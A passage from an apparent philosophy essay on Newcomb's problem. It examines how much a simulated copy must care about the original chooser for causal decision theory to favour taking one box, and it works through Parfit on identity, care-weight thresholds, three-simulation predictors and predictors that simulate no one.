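In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit expected branches to have some concern for each other. If he divided in two, and one successor became a novelist and the other a philosopher, each would be glad of the other's success, as parents are of their children's. But he foresaw conflict if both wanted to elope with the same person. Maria's copy has no such conflict with the original, because it has no use for the money and loses nothing by leaving the note.

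Neal's comparison between the original and one's future self can also support the opposite conclusion. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, agreed that his relation to himself tomorrow was no closer than his relation to a replica, but concluded that he should care *less* about tomorrow. For a causal theorist in Newcomb's problem, the choice between these conclusions makes little difference because the care weight is a ratio. If she stops feeling any special concern for her own future, she will value the million less whether she is the original or the copy. If she values it equally in both cases, her care weight is still 1.

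Parfit also distinguished this direct concern for oneself from concern that derives from other aims, such as finishing a project or protecting one's family. Someone who changed her mind about personal identity would still have the second kind of concern, and so would a copy. If the original would spend the million on her children, a copy that remembers raising them has a reason to want the original to have the money. The same is true of the charity in Neal's 2006 paper.

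Some philosophers think that self-interest doesn't rest on resemblance or continuity. Brink (2012), in *Sidgwick and the rationale for rational egoism*, separates theories on which it matters who receives a benefit, such as rational egoism, from theories on which it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines rational egoism as the view that I ought to do something if and only if, and because, it maximizes *my* self-interest. Egoists usually add that it doesn't matter when I receive the benefit. For them, Maria in an hour is still Maria, however much she has changed, and Neal has confused a change in a person with a change from one person to another.

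Neal could answer as Parfit did, that there is no deep fact about who is "me" beyond the physical and psychological connections. But that answer needs an argument that isn't in the footnote. Indifference to the original therefore seems coherent, though unusual. It also offers little protection against threats. *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (Elga 2004) argues that you should think it just as likely that you are a newly made duplicate as that you are the original. If that is right, a purely selfish person has to take seriously any threat to torture her duplicate, since she may be the one who suffers.

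### How much concern is enough

At even odds, a care weight above 0.001 is enough to favour one box under CDT. For any probability *p* of being the copy, one box is better if

*p* × *c* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000

which means that *c* must be greater than (1 − *p*)/(1,000 × *p*). This threshold rises if the chooser doubts that a simulation would be conscious, because an unconscious program is nobody the chooser could be.

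| What the chooser believes | Chance of being the copy | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation is certainly conscious | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| There is a 10% chance that it is conscious (thirding) | 1/11 | 0.01 |
| There is a 10% chance that it is conscious (halfing) | 1/20 | 0.019 |
| There is a 2% chance that it is conscious (halfing) | 1/100 | 0.099 |

Even someone who doubts functionalism and feels little for the original should therefore take one box, because at even odds a little concern is enough. In Parfit's story of the faulty scanner, the dying traveller takes "a little" consolation from the thought that a replica will look after his children and finish his book.

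But the threshold is low only because the prize is a thousand times the sure amount and the copy gives up nothing of its own. Neal notes that some versions of the problem use a ratio of 100 or 10. At a ratio of 10 and even odds, *c* has to exceed 0.1, and if the prize were only $2,000, it would have to exceed 0.5. With the original amounts, if choosing one box gave the copy a headache it would pay $10,000 to avoid, the threshold at even odds would rise from 0.001 to 0.011.

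*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a forum essay about a version in which the chooser can see into both boxes, relies on the same large ratio. It argues that even a fairly small chance of being simulated is enough reason to take one box, because doing so could raise the final payoff a thousandfold. It adds that if the predictor runs two simulations, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both put that chance at 2/3. Neither point supports taking one box unless the simulated chooser wants a higher final payoff.

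A mathematics student who posted the simulation argument on LessWrong before Neal's 2026 paper noticed this gap. The student assumed that a simulated agent would try to benefit its counterpart in the real world, and admitted that the theory might fail here. The student added that anyone designing such an agent would want it to behave this way. That is true, but the designer's wishes don't give a reason to an agent that already exists and doesn't care about its counterpart.

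The inequality also assumes that the copy's values and the original's can be compared on one scale. Neal stipulates that participants care only about money, and that each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. If the million is worth only a hundred times as much to the original as the $1,000, the threshold at even odds is 0.01. Neal also stipulates that participants don't care what other participants receive. Taken literally, that would mean the copy doesn't care about the original, so his argument needs an exception for the person the copy resembles.

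We can define *c* by what a single chooser would accept before she knows whether she is the original or the copy. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and is indifferent between getting $1,000 if she is the original and having the original get $100,000 if she is the copy. Then *c* is 0.01. But as with the leverage penalty, we can't tell from her choice alone how much she cares and how likely she thinks each case is. Something else has to settle the odds, as the single simulation does in Neal's example.

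### Three simulations and eight cents

A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly may run several simulations and follow the majority. Neal works out the case of three. Suppose the original and all three copies take one box with the same probability *x*, each using a separate random process. Most of the copies will take one box with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³, so the original can expect

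$1,000,000 × [3*x*²(1 − *x*) + *x*³] + $1,000 × (1 − *x*)

This is highest when *x*(1 − *x*) is 1/6,000, or when *x* is about 0.99983. The best plan is therefore to take both boxes at random about once in 6,000 times, which is worth $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The plan gains because the original earns an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, and one copy doing so doesn't change the majority. This adds about 17 cents on average, and the risk that two copies take both boxes at once costs about eight.

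The plan also looks right to the choosers themselves. Each has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, and a copy's choice matters only if the other two copies disagree. The advantage of one box is then

¾ × 2*x*(1 − *x*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

which is zero at the same value of *x*. EDT gives the same result, because what tells you about the others is the probability you settle on, not how your own random choice comes out.

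Neal concludes that the original and the copies can't be a single person who necessarily makes one choice. The example refutes the claim that they must all *act* alike. But someone choosing one policy for all four would pick the same *x*, so the example is not an objection to updateless choice.

Neal doesn't mention that always taking both boxes is also stable, for the same reason that always testifying was stable for Dorothea. An original who always takes both boxes gets only $1,000.

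Weak concern also starts to cost the choosers money. If choosers with a care weight of *c* settle on taking one box at all, they settle where *x*(1 − *x*) = 1/(6,000*c*).

| Care weight | Chance of taking one box | What the original can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | $1,000,000.08 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | about $999,200 |
| 0.001 | 78.9% | about $885,000 |
| Below 1/1,500 | 0% | $1,000 |

With one simulation, the copy makes the same choice at any care weight above the threshold. With three simulations, copies who care only slightly cost the original more than $100,000, because each takes both boxes too often.

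### Predictors with nobody inside

None of this applies to a predictor that doesn't simulate anyone. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and food. A predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores and be right 80 percent of the time, far above the 50.05 percent threshold for EDT to favour taking one box. Such a predictor only works out which group a participant belongs to and uses what it knows about that group. It doesn't run a model of the participant, so the participant couldn't be a simulation inside it.

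If the predictor runs no simulations, the chooser has no chance of being the copy. Neal thinks the chooser should then take both boxes, for the same reason that the smoker with the bad gene should smoke. The chooser's background influences both the choice and the prediction, and taking one box doesn't change that background. Cooper and colleagues would let the chooser reason as if even this predictor ran simulations.

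Neal tries to weaken the appeal of taking one box by describing an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and none if most would take both. Each person's choice is still evidence of what the majority would do, so EDT still favours taking one. But either everyone's opaque box contains a million dollars or no one's does, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. The argument that people who take one box end up rich therefore fails here. It still has some force when predictions differ between groups, because people in the groups whose boxes are filled are more likely to take one box.

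A participant might instead suspect that she is one of the people Neal's predictor must first test to learn how people choose. The predictor deceives these test subjects about how much it already knows, and their choices influence its later predictions. But the money would go to strangers, and Neal's rules exclude both concern for other participants and doubts about the set-up. A test subject who did care about strangers might have a causal reason to take one box.

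Some predictors may use more than group statistics but less than a full simulation, modeling a person closely without creating anyone conscious. Neal says that we understand consciousness too poorly to know whether such predictors are possible. If they are, they would be the best case for functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that people should choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs. Neal thinks this theory adds nothing when the simulation is conscious, because causal decision theory already recommends taking one box. A simulation might also be conscious but so crude that the simulated person notices flaws in the world. A person who sees flaws should then take one box and a person who sees none should take both, so the predictor will often be wrong.

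### Choosers who are programs

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human closely enough to get every choice right. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and a small error in a memory or a reaction could change the decision. He briefly considers artificial intelligences running on ordinary digital computers, which don't have this problem. A predictor could copy the program and its artificial surroundings exactly, run the copy on a faster computer, and learn the decision before the original program reached it.

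Neal sets this case aside because Newcomb's problem is about what humans should do, and he isn't sure the right choice would be the same for a program. One would first have to settle Bostrom's question of whether an exact duplicate has an experience of its own. Neal leaves that question open, and asks whether one computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors would also count as two.

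If there are two beings, the duplicate may ask why it should care about the other, as Maria's copy may. If there is only one, ordinary self-interest is enough reason to care. Since exact duplicates can't randomize independently, running three of them would not bring an extra eight cents.
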